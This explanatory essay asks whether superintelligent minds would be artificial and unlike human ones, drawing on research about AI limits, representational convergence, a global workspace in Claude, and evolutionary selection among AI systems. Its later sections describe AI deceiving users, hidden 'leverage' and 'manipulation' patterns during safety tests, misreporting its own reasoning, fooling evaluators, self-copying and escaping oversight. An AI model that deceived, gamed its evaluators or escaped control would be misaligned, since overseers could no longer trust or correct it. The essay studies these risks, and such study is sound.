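djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls leading AI systems superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. The Riemann proof was a joint effort, however. Alpöge says that he found a substitute for a technique in an older proof of a similar result, and he credits Claude with crucial later steps.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers. Results elsewhere are more mixed. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. OpenAI advertises a score of 99.9 per cent for Astra, but that score relied on features OpenAI had designed to help the model manage its working memory. With the organisers' standard software, Astra scored 63 per cent. It also came last in OpenAI's own comparison on Humanity's Last Exam, a wide-ranging set of expert questions.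 On ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, its score fell from 100 to 39 per cent on a version that left out historical vulnerabilities, which the model could have learned about in training.

### Is there a ceiling just above us?

Every mind has limits, but a limit that applies to all minds may be far above human ability. No intelligence could beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses, because the adult already plays perfectly. Perfect play must exist in chess too, and although nobody has found it, computers play much better than any person.

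Some problems become exponentially harder as they grow. Finding the best combination of n yes-or-no decisions by trying every combination takes 2^n trials, so each extra decision doubles the work. A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more decisions in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. Even the 23 orders of magnitude in Forethought's central estimate would add only 76 decisions.

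This arithmetic limits any mind that has to try every combination, but few practical problems require that. Sotala points out that many problems that are intractable in general have efficient solutions in special cases. A delivery company needs only a shorter route between a thousand addresses than its competitors use, not the shortest possible one. A more able mind could find better methods, and the 43,000-fold gain from algorithms in production planning suggests that people had missed many.

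Chaotic systems limit prediction in a similar way. If an error in measuring such a system starts at size d and doubles every T days, it reaches size D after

t = T × log₂(D/d)

days. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements a million times more precise would then extend the forecast by 20 doublings, or 40 days. The real gain would be smaller, since errors in small-scale motions such as gusts grow much faster.

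A superintelligence would therefore be no better than we are at naming the date of a storm five years ahead. But many goals don't depend on such forecasts. A pilot gets through turbulence by correcting course rather than predicting each gust, and a faster mind could make corrections sooner. Engineers can design a sea wall from the average frequency of storms. Chaos would cancel a powerful mind's advantage only where success depends on detailed long-range prediction.

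In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram describes a more general obstacle, which he calls computational irreducibility. We can work out what a twelve-hour clock will show in a million hours by dividing a million by 12 and moving the hour hand forward by the remainder, 4. An irreducible system has no such general shortcut, and the only way to learn what it will do is to work through every step.

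Wolfram also proposes that, above a low threshold, almost all systems can carry out computations as sophisticated as any others. This proposal, which remains unproven, concerns what a system could compute with unlimited time and memory, so it doesn't imply that bigger brains would gain nothing. A person with a pencil could follow any computer program, but might need decades for what a processor does in half a second.

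Wolfram thinks bigger brains would have some advantage. He argues that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that allow shortcuts. Science progresses by finding them, and a bigger brain could keep more of them in mind at once. No finite brain could find them all, so irreducibility limits every mind, but it gives no reason to think human minds are near that limit.

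In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities and cannot be measured on one scale, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do. Kelly also expected trade-offs, so that no mind could be best at everything.

Astra's uneven results support Kelly's description of present systems. But one mind can be better than another at almost everything even if no single scale measures both. Most adults, for example, reason, plan and read better than a four-year-old. Trade-offs between abilities are also harshest when capacity is fixed, as it is inside a skull. A designer with more hardware can add a new specialised ability without giving up an old one.

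François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that ability depends on a mind's environment and culture as well as its brain. A person who grew up without language or education would achieve very little. Most of what people can do relies on books, tools and institutions that others have built over centuries. People with exceptionally high IQs also rarely achieve exceptional things. Chollet concluded that a better brain alone would not greatly increase ability.

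The ARC-AGI-3 results fit Chollet's view, since the same model did far better with different software around it. But culture only helps a brain that can use it. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, and none learned to talk. Language models already learn from a large share of what people have written, and many copies could add to that culture together. Chollet's argument is a good reason to doubt that an isolated mind could do much, but it does not show a limit to what a society of artificial minds could do.

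Chollet is more convincing when he argues that the outside world can hold a mind back, since a more able mind still has to deal with whatever makes a task difficult. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) observes that forecasters give much more thought to how good AI might become than to how hard particular technologies are to build. It suggests choosing one technology, assuming a certain number of AI workers with known abilities, and estimating how long they would take. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build it within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Such work can succeed, as it did when Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel.

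### Could a bigger brain have thoughts that we cannot?

Quality superintelligence would be most striking if it involved ideas beyond our grasp, which Wolfram thinks is possible. He notes that human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words and wonders whether brain size sets that number. Artificial neural networks can already contain millions of patterns that work somewhat like concepts, most of which have no name in any language. He doesn't know how many of these patterns would be useful outside the network that formed them.

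A bigger brain might also have a larger working memory. People can hold perhaps five to seven items in mind at once, which limits how deeply they can nest one phrase inside another. A mind with more working memory could follow longer chains of qualification or control more moving parts. Wolfram's example is the quadcopter, an aircraft with four rotors. People learned to fly helicopters by hand, but they could not control quadcopters until computers took over most of the work.

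He expects the largest gains to come from abstraction. Mathematicians build new concepts on older ones, from numbers to functions to spaces of functions, and a bigger brain could probably take this further. It might also notice analogies between distant fields that no single person has time to learn. A person talking to such a mind could understand as little as a dog that listens to a conversation about philosophy and recognises only an occasional "sit" or "fetch".

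All this is conjecture, and some of Wolfram's own experience suggests otherwise. Once he understands an advanced abstraction, he usually finds that it uses familiar patterns of reasoning. His computer language makes heavy use of functions that act on other functions, and programmers learning it often struggle with this idea for months, then grasp it quite quickly. In such cases people needed education rather than a bigger brain, but Wolfram suspects that reaching higher abstractions takes both.

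The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may help to show which matters more. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is far too long for any human to check. Claude's draft runs to more than 250,000 pages. Reading it at ten minutes a page, eight hours a day, would take about 14 years. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

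A proof can be too long for people to follow even if they could understand every idea in it. Alpöge intends to learn the argument and write it up properly, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein has already published a draft explanation, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports. If mathematicians can reduce the proof to a paper they understand, Claude's advantage was mainly that it could work faster and for longer. If they try for years and still cannot explain why the proof works, that would be the first good evidence that a machine can use a concept people cannot grasp.

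## Would the most powerful minds resemble human ones?

A silicon mind would differ from ours in its material, but it could still share our organisation and ways of thinking. Many people expect it not to, mainly because so many kinds of mind could exist. The philosopher Aaron Sloman gave this idea its usual name in a 1984 paper, *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018) includes every mind that evolved on Earth, any that evolved elsewhere or could have evolved but didn't, and every artificial mind that anyone might build. He adds that features found together in people may occur separately in other minds. For example, an AI might be aware of its surroundings without feeling emotion or being able to suffer.

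In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky maps the space of possible minds. All humans fit in a tiny dot on this map, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ much from one another. He writes that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

### Does a small dot put the best mind elsewhere?

Even if human minds are only a tiny fraction of possible minds, it does not follow that the most capable design is almost certainly nonhuman. The fraction depends on how one counts designs. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as a piece of software and concludes that there are infinitely many. Any finite group is a vanishing share of an infinite collection, whether it is human minds or the thousand most capable minds.

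Yudkowsky counts only minds that a trillion bits can specify, which allows about 2 to the power of a trillion designs. But nearly all strings of bits that long are gibberish, so their number is little evidence of which designs are most capable. Ability isn't scattered at random among designs, since most random changes to a working brain make it worse. The size of the dot representing human minds therefore doesn't give the odds of finding the best design there.

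Yudkowsky himself uses the map to warn against generalising about all minds, because each possible design is another chance for the generalisation to fail. The claim that all the most powerful minds will be unlike ours is a generalisation of that kind.

A better argument starts from the constraints on human brains, which had to pass through a birth canal, run on 20 watts, grow from a single cell and help people reproduce. When engineers drop a constraint, the best design usually changes, as bridges did when steel replaced stone. A mind with megawatts of power and a building's worth of space would probably work best if it were organised differently from ours. This doesn't tell us how different it would be, or in which respects.

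The answer also depends on what the mind is for. Sloman's *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* recommends studying designs together with "niches", the sets of requirements that different minds have to meet. The best mind for steering a space probe may be a poor one for running a hospital, so there may be no single most powerful design.

Even if a very strange design were best, people might never find it, because engineers usually start with something they know and change it. In the discussion after Wilczek's 2019 talk, the roboticist Rodney Brooks said he had never persuaded his students or employees to build a robot with three arms. They found the idea too "icky", although he thought a third arm would allow a better design.

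### What can software do that a brain cannot?

Software minds would differ from human ones in some ways, whatever their design. A program can stop in the middle of a thought, stay in storage for a century and resume where it left off. Anyone with spare hardware can also copy it exactly. By contrast, Bostrom points out in the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, people reproduce slowly, and each child begins helpless, remembering nothing its parents learned.

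Software is also easier to edit than a biological brain. In Bostrom's example, researchers add neurons to one area of a brain emulation's cortex, or make the existing ones more excitable, and see what happens. They could try this on a copy and delete the copy if the change did harm, though this would raise serious ethical problems if emulations are conscious.

Bostrom also expects designers to add specialised modules. Seeing feels easy because evolution gave us dedicated machinery for it, but we have to use general-purpose thinking for engineering and business strategy, which makes them feel hard. An artificial mind could have dedicated machinery for those subjects too.

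Adding new senses would be even simpler. Wilczek notes that human eyes reduce a narrow part of the spectrum to three crude averages and do not detect polarisation. A machine could see ultraviolet light with an ultraviolet camera. Brooks expected household robots to sense Wi-Fi signals, detect a person's breathing and see the warm patch someone had left on a sofa.

Merging what copies have learned is the most radical of these abilities. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, points out that identical copies of a neural network can share the changes to their weights directly, whereas people learn from one another slowly, through words and examples.

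Suppose that N copies start with the same weights, w, and that each reads a different book. Copy number i works out a set of adjustments, gᵢ, that would reduce its own errors. All the copies then make the average adjustment:

w → w − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Every copy still has the same weights afterwards, and each has learned something from all N books. Developers already train large models this way, dividing the text among many processors.

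Sending weight changes is much faster than talking, as a rough calculation shows. An English sentence carries perhaps 100 bits of information. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, can send a full set of changes in 8 × 10^12 bits, about as many as in 80 billion sentences. A person who spoke one sentence every five seconds would need almost 13,000 years to say them all. This overstates the machine's advantage, because many of those bits carry little new knowledge, but even if only one in a thousand is useful, the person would still need almost 13 years.

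Brains cannot share knowledge this way because each person's connections suit that person's own neurons. Hinton argues that digital computers avoid this problem but use a lot of energy to make every chip follow the same instructions exactly. Hardware that exploited the quirks of its components could use much less, but whatever it learned would work only on that device and would be lost when the device failed. He calls this "mortal computation".

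Part of that trade-off may be avoidable. In *AI Is Evolving*, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika expect chips with millions of processing units per square centimetre, all working at once on information stored beside them, as neurons do. Engineers could load a set of weights onto such a chip, which would then adjust them as it learned. These chips would organise their work much more like a brain, but their weights could still be copied, at least until each chip had adapted to its own quirks.

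Merging also has limits. Bostrom notes that minds can exchange memories directly only if they store them in a common format, which the first brain emulations would not have. So a population of emulations might contain many exact copies of a few people, and these copies would still have to explain things to one another.

These abilities would make an artificial mind's life very unlike ours. Fear of death, love of children and concern for reputation make sense for an animal with one body and one life. A program with a recent backup has less need of them, but it could still fear death if its designers had copied it from a human or trained it on human data.

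### Why might different minds reach the same ideas?

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that we could talk to intelligent aliens because they would think in ways similar to ours. All problem-solvers have limited time, space and materials, and he thought these limits would push them towards the same few ideas.

Minsky's best evidence came from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They worked through the simplest Turing machines, imaginary computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a short list of rules. Among the first few thousand, some machines stopped, many erased their data and most repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by making a string of symbols one symbol longer, again and again. Minsky concluded that any search that tries simple processes first will find ordinary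 counting long before it finds an alternative.

Arithmetic is also hard to alter. If 139 and 145 were the same number, their difference, 6, would be zero, and 4 plus 5 would equal 3. A shepherd using this system could combine flocks of 4 and 5 sheep and count only 3.

Minsky extended the argument to objects. The features of a scene with 50 features can combine in 2^50 ways, about a quadrillion. A mind that compared whole scenes would never see the same thing twice, so it could not learn from experience. He therefore expected every intelligence to divide the world into objects, look for causes and break large goals into smaller ones.

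Minsky called his own arguments "very weak" and accepted that they might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, while a species is still concerned with survival and control of the physical world. That is a large concession if the question is about the most powerful minds. Shared arithmetic is also weak evidence of resemblance, since pocket calculators do arithmetic too. Minsky expected his principle to fail for complicated ideas, which can vary in many ways, so it would probably fail for motives, which are complicated.

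Biology offers similar evidence. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens that focuses light on a retina, because physics allows few good ways to form an image. But their nervous systems are organised very differently, with most of an octopus's neurons in its arms.

### Do AI models form the same picture of the world?

Researchers can now test for convergence inside artificial neural networks. A network turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers, called a representation, and gives similar lists to things it treats as similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a single model of reality. They named the idea after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, because pictures and text are like two shadows of the same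 world.

They give several reasons to expect this. Few representations work for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove a version for an idealised world, in which some common training methods lead a network to measure the similarity of two things, a and b, as

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, while P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities that each occurs. Suppose that snow and skis each appear in 1 per cent of scenes, and together in 0.5 per cent. They then occur together 50 times more often than chance would predict, and K is the logarithm of that ratio, log 50. A network trained on pictures and another trained on text would arrive at the same value, because the frequencies depend on the world rather than on the kind of data.

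The proof requires every event to have exactly one picture and one description. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data don't meet this condition. For example, no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description can't fully convey a solar eclipse.

One test of this idea on real models used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each item, a vision model picked the ten most similar pictures and a language model picked the ten most similar captions. The score is the share of these choices that matched. More capable language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two of the ten choices on average. Chance alone would give about 0.01 with the 1,024 items used.

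Later tests have narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can score higher on similarity by chance. This is because they represent each item with a longer list of numbers and have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs of pictures and captions to measure how high unrelated data would score. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Different models still placed the same items close together, but the distances between those items did not match.

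The size of the collection matters even more. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues increased it from 1,024 items to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, two models may choose the same picture of a car because it is the only one. In a large collection, the vision model may choose a car seen from the same angle, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept their agreement as the collection grew, so the test did not cause the drop. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

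*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) defends a little more of the original idea. The study connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links. As models got larger, their networks increasingly linked the same pairs of items, even across the whole collection, but the lengths of the links matched much less.

All of these tests compare artificial networks with one another. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), if brains share the same picture of reality, larger and more competent models should also match brain activity better. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) notes that networks predict some of the activity in human and animal brains. But Gröger and colleagues warn that a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit brain recordings without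 being much like a brain.

A simpler explanation for some of the agreement is that people wrote the captions and nearly all the text, and chose what to photograph. Models may be converging on how people describe the world rather than on the world itself. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make models more human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

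A fairer test would use a system that had learned nothing from people. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess only by playing itself. It rediscovered many standard openings, but it gave up pieces for long-term advantages more readily than most grandmasters. Chess is a simple game with fixed rules, so this shows only that some human ideas are good enough for a machine to find independently.

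### A workspace that nobody designed

Stronger evidence of a similar organisation appeared in July 2026. According to global workspace theory, a brain runs many specialised processes in parallel without our awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared "workspace", where all of these processes can use it. We can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic.

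They first looked for concepts that the model was ready to put into words. For each word or part of a word, they calculated which pattern of activity inside the model would make it more likely to appear in the output, immediately or later. They averaged the effect over a thousand texts, which removed patterns that mattered in only one context. The remaining patterns account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity at any layer.

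The model also used these patterns for much of its deliberate reasoning. When the researchers asked it to silently work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the patterns for 9 and then 7 became active. In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French and gave the country's old currency as the franc, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It evidently needed the workspace to answer questions but not for routine writing.

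Anthropic invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark. Nobody built a workspace into the model or trained it to have one, so they think it appeared because it is useful for flexible planning. If they are right, other capable minds may need one too, much as animals that rely on sharp vision need something like a lens.

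The evidence does not yet show that powerful minds need a workspace like ours. Gurnee and colleagues searched for patterns linked to words, a criterion borrowed from the study of human consciousness, so anything they found was bound to resemble us in that respect. The other similarities are more impressive because the search did not select for them. But the model learned from a vast amount of human writing, and it may have acquired a workspace because people describe their thoughts one at a time. Finding a workspace in a system trained without human language would be much better evidence that powerful minds need one.

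The similarities are also incomplete:

| | Human brain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the workspace | 3 or 4 | About 25 concepts, which may amount to about six separate ideas |
| Where the workspace is | Probably special neurons with long fibres | Spread over the units that do everything else |
| What keeps a thought active | Signals that circulate between regions | Mostly a single pass through the layers for each token |
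| Memory of past episodes | Lasting | None that endures |

Dehaene and Naccache add that the model has no body and produces no activity when nobody is using it. They note that generating one token after another partly makes up for the lack of circulating signals, because each new token becomes part of the model's next input.

Language models also differ from people in what they do automatically. They keep a running count of the characters in each line, because it helps them predict where the line will end. Few people could do that while writing. Models also add differently. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer, while another worked out that the last digit was 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

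So the model had learned our explanation of addition without learning our method. People, too, often give confident but false accounts of how they reached a decision, but this is still a reason not to infer how a machine thinks from what it writes. The failures of current models also suggest that they think differently from people. With standard software, GPT-6 Astra does much worse on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are meant to be easy for people, than on the hardest FrontierMath problems.

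Current models look more human in their reactions. During safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found internal patterns for "panic", "leverage" and "manipulation" that did not appear in the model's answers. When the model was told to suppress a thought and failed, the pattern for "damn" became active. Whether or not the model feels anything, these reactions probably come from human writing, because a program with no body has no obvious need for them.

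That kind of resemblance is easy to change. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" became active in its workspace. Developers could also make a mind's motives less human, deliberately or by mistake. Powerful minds may stay similar to ours in arithmetic, broad categories and perhaps a workspace because they face the same problems, but those shared problems give us much less reason to expect human motives.

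### Starting from a human brain

A brain emulation would begin with the organisation and motives of a human mind. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that engineers will be able to run a copied brain long before they understand it. The emulations he describes therefore keep recognisable human personalities, and engineers can successfully make only small adjustments to them.

Brain emulation is far behind language models. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* divides the task into recording the activity of neurons, mapping their connections and building computer models. In 2024 researchers completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but a human brain has about 600,000 times as many. A map is also not enough, because it does not record how each cell responds or how its connections change with learning. In the discussion of Wilczek's talk, the physicist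 Neil Gershenfeld said that microscopes could already image every synapse in slices of mouse brain. Wilczek replied that this was very far from having a working brain, or even part of one.

Once an emulation worked, its owners could edit it. At a thousand times human speed, a year-long trial of an edited mind would take less than nine hours. If edited minds did more valuable work, the owners would have a reason to continue, and hundreds of small changes could add up to a mind no longer recognisable as a person.

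Some parts of an emulated brain might be hard to change. Yudkowsky mentions ATP synthase, a molecular machine that supplies energy inside cells. It has stayed nearly the same for two billion years in animals, plants and bacteria, because so much else depends on it that most changes would be fatal. The oldest parts of the brain's design may be like that. An edited emulation might gain new senses and a far larger memory but keep the human systems of attention and emotion, because nobody could remove them without breaking the rest of the mind. Those systems would last only until someone understood the brain well enough to rebuild it, or found that a mind built from scratch worked better.

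People who add machines to their own brains would also start out close to human. Wilczek expects people to become "cyborgs" gradually, beginning with children who grow up using smart devices and think differently from today's adults. When Brooks described robots with unfamiliar senses, the computer scientist Daniel Hillis suggested that people's perceptions would also be very different by the time such robots existed. Changes in people might therefore narrow the gap between them and machines.

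The living part of a hybrid would eventually limit its speed. If a tenth of the hybrid's thinking had to pass through neurons at their usual speed, then by Amdahl's formula the whole could never think more than ten times faster than an unaided person. To go much faster, the hybrid would have to leave most decisions to its artificial part and consult the brain only occasionally, perhaps about its goals. Such a hybrid might keep human goals for a long time, even though very little of its thinking took place in a human brain.

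## Would such minds be built and come to predominate?

Even if the best possible mind would be artificial and unlike ours, people might never build it, or might keep it rare. "Predominate" can also mean either making up the largest share or being in control. Humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the total weight of mammals, according to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, but the livestock are under human control. Artificial minds could likewise do most of the world's thinking while people still decided what those minds should think about.

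### Why would anyone build them?

The historian of science Steven Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, proposes an "Intelligence Principle", which holds that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". His reason is that knowledge gives its holder an advantage. He thinks that our species displaced other early humans because it was more intelligent, and that a society that refuses to improve its intelligence may lose to one that improves its own.

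Dick applies this to the whole universe. The oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago, so if intelligence takes five billion years to evolve, the first civilisations could be 7.5 billion years old. He expects a technological civilisation to replace its living minds with artificial ones within about a thousand years. A civilisation that lasted a billion years would be biological for only a millionth of its history, so he concludes that only one civilisation in a million is biological today.

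That figure depends on how long civilisations last. If they typically lasted 10,000 years, one in ten would be biological, and if they all collapsed within a few centuries, none would make the change. Dick admits that the only known case is our own, that there is no accepted theory of how cultures evolve, and that he is mostly extrapolating from current trends. His principle is more believable as a claim about competition than about what every society wants, because then only one society has to go ahead, provided the others suffer for staying behind.

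Wilczek names three groups who will want more intelligent machines. Consumers want servants and an edge over other people, for themselves and their children. Armies want better weapons, which worries him because the goals of a military AI could easily go wrong. Space explorers want something tougher than a human body, which needs water and supplies and has little protection from radiation.

A machine can serve people without being superintelligent, and few buyers want one with plans of its own. The buyers most likely to pay for minds far beyond ours are those seeking an advantage over a rival, such as armies. They lose that advantage when the rival buys the same thing, so they have no natural stopping point.

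In *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (Nautilus, 2015), Rees sees little practical purpose in sending people into space, because robots are improving and cost much less to send. He accepts that a robot on Mars may miss discoveries that no human geologist would overlook. Journeys beyond the nearest stars would take longer than a human lifetime, so he leaves them to "post-humans", which might be silicon machines or living creatures that had become immortal or learned to hibernate.

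In *Why First Contact Could Be With Artificial Life*, Rees adds that inorganic minds would need no atmosphere and might prefer to build in zero gravity. Most of the available energy is in space, because nearly all of the Sun's light misses the Earth. If machines used a thousandth of that light, people could keep the whole Earth and still control only a tiny share of the energy in use. But that would happen only if machines expanded into space, and Rees says that minds which design their successors need not be aggressive or expansionist.

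### Could selection favour them without anyone deciding it?

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines a population of "uploads", his word for brain emulations. Some of them rent a module that does arithmetic better than they can, and later rent modules for language and even for decisions about their personal lives. Uploads who prefer to do everything themselves are less efficient, and over time they lose out. Bostrom concedes that modules might work well only in bundles about as complex as a human mind. He sees no strong reason to expect this, because the way human minds are organized may be best only under the limits of living neurons.

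Copying would speed up the competition. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double within days. At one doubling every three days, a single mind would have a billion copies after 90 days if someone supplied the hardware. No economy grows that quickly, so without limits on copying, each copy's income would fall until it barely covered the cost of running that copy.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, extends the argument to AI systems in general. He relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin, which are enough for natural selection in any material:

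1. Variation: individuals differ.
2. Inheritance: later versions resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential success: some variants spread faster than others.

Biologists use the Price equation to calculate how selection changes the average value of a trait, z, from one generation to the next:

change in average z = Cov(f, z) / f̄ + D

Here f is fitness, the number of successors an individual has, and f̄ is average fitness. Cov(f, z) is the covariance between fitness and the trait z, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to have more successors. D is the average difference in the trait between parents and their successors, with more weight given to parents who have more successors.

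Suppose one AI system in ten deceives its users, who like these systems enough to make 20 per cent more copies of each than of an honest one. Average fitness is then 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.02, and the covariance between deception and fitness is 0.1 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 1.02 = 0.018. If successors are exact copies, D is zero and the deceptive share rises from 10 to 11.8 per cent in one generation. But if developers retrain the successors and make a fifth of the deceptive ones honest, D is about −0.024 and the share falls to 9.4 per cent. Deliberate redesign can therefore make a trait rarer even while customers favour it.

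### Do AI systems meet the three conditions?

AI systems vary because companies build different models and customers adapt them to different jobs. This variation comes from designers, not from copying, since digital copies are normally exact. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) treats this as a weakness of current AI. A single large model cannot generate heritable variation by itself, so the paper suggests deliberately introducing mutations and running a swarm of slightly different models.

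Inheritance applies less strictly to AI. Hendrycks argues that even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse designs and data that worked. Boudry and Friederich reply that companies also borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes replace a design completely, so a new model may have no clear parents. Natural selection works best on small changes within separate family lines, so they argue that it explains less about the result when lines mix and designs change in large jumps.

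Differential success is the easiest condition to confirm, because people run some models on huge numbers of machines and retire others. But Boudry and Friederich point out that this resembles the breeding of domestic animals more than evolution in the wild. Breeders can choose docile and obedient animals, so even a fierce competition among breeds may have very gentle winners. The two philosophers use "going feral" to mean AI systems reproducing without human supervision, and they agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if this happened.

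All three conditions therefore hold to some degree, but which minds spread depends on who chooses them. Customers mostly want ability, so even well-controlled selection should spread more capable minds. Hendrycks's further conclusion, that the most influential AI systems will be selfish, needs more support. He expects companies with weaker rules to do better, such as one that tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law rather than not to break it. He adds that a system can spread by only appearing useful.

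Harris (2026) examines that last possibility in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. In his model, AI systems design their successors and people decide how much computing power each one gets. Average fitness need not rise, because a program may design a worse one, which designs a worse one still. Harris proves that average fitness does approach the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of copies of itself. The second condition is plausible for software, which can be copied exactly, though developers could break it by retiring every old model.

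Fitness in this model is whatever people reward. If fooling the evaluators earns a system computing power beyond what its real ability earns, both ability and deception spread. Harris suggests rewarding performance on well-defined computing tasks, which a system cannot pass by winning people over. His model leaves out how AI systems might communicate with each other or try to adapt to human behaviour, so it may miss subtler ways of earning rewards.

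In 2026, researchers disagreed in the journal PNAS about how close AI is to escaping human selection. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which that control erodes. They wrote in their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating and parasitism, even in very simple systems. Boudry answered that they overstated how near the danger is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection.

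Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, objected that regulators cannot act on the distinction until someone defines measurable signs that a system has moved from one side to the other. An obvious sign would be a system obtaining its own computing power and copying itself without permission. Breaking out of a test environment would be a step in that direction, but not enough.

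### Losing influence to obedient machines

People could lose control even if no AI system rebelled. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human work. Wages make up about 60 per cent of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. That reason would weaken if the government were funded by taxes on AI profits instead.

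In their account, competition drives the change. A company that insists on human approval for every decision falls behind one that lets machines decide. People stop training for work they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines still more necessary. Laws could protect human jobs, but companies that profit from AI would have more money to influence those laws.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford land, energy and food, from relative disempowerment, in which they stay prosperous but have less and less say. Bostrom makes a similar distinction between dying out and becoming a shrinking fraction of the whole. Suppose people's part of an economy starts at 99 per cent and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the rest, run by and for machines, grows by 10 per cent a year. After a century people would be seven times richer, but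 their share would have fallen to about 5 per cent.

The argument is strongest on incentives, because it does not require machines to have bad motives or any sudden leap in ability. It is weaker on whether people would let the process finish, since owners of machines would still receive income, which voters could tax and share out. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also observes that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI, which is far from guaranteed.

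### What could prevent it?

A natural disaster could wipe people out before they build such minds, but these disasters are probably too rare to matter. Dick cites estimates that an asteroid or comet large enough to make civilisation collapse hits Earth about once every 300,000 years. The chance of one in the next thousand years is therefore about a third of 1 per cent.

Disasters of our own making are a greater threat. Bostrom (2009) reports that the philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction within five centuries at 30 per cent, partly because of a controversial statistical argument. That is about 7 per cent a century. Rees gave us no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. By his own estimate, then, there is a large chance that nobody will be left to build the minds he predicts, unless they are built before then. Dick, however, expects some part of civilisation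 to survive even a nuclear war without having to start again. If AI itself destroyed humanity, artificial minds might still predominate.

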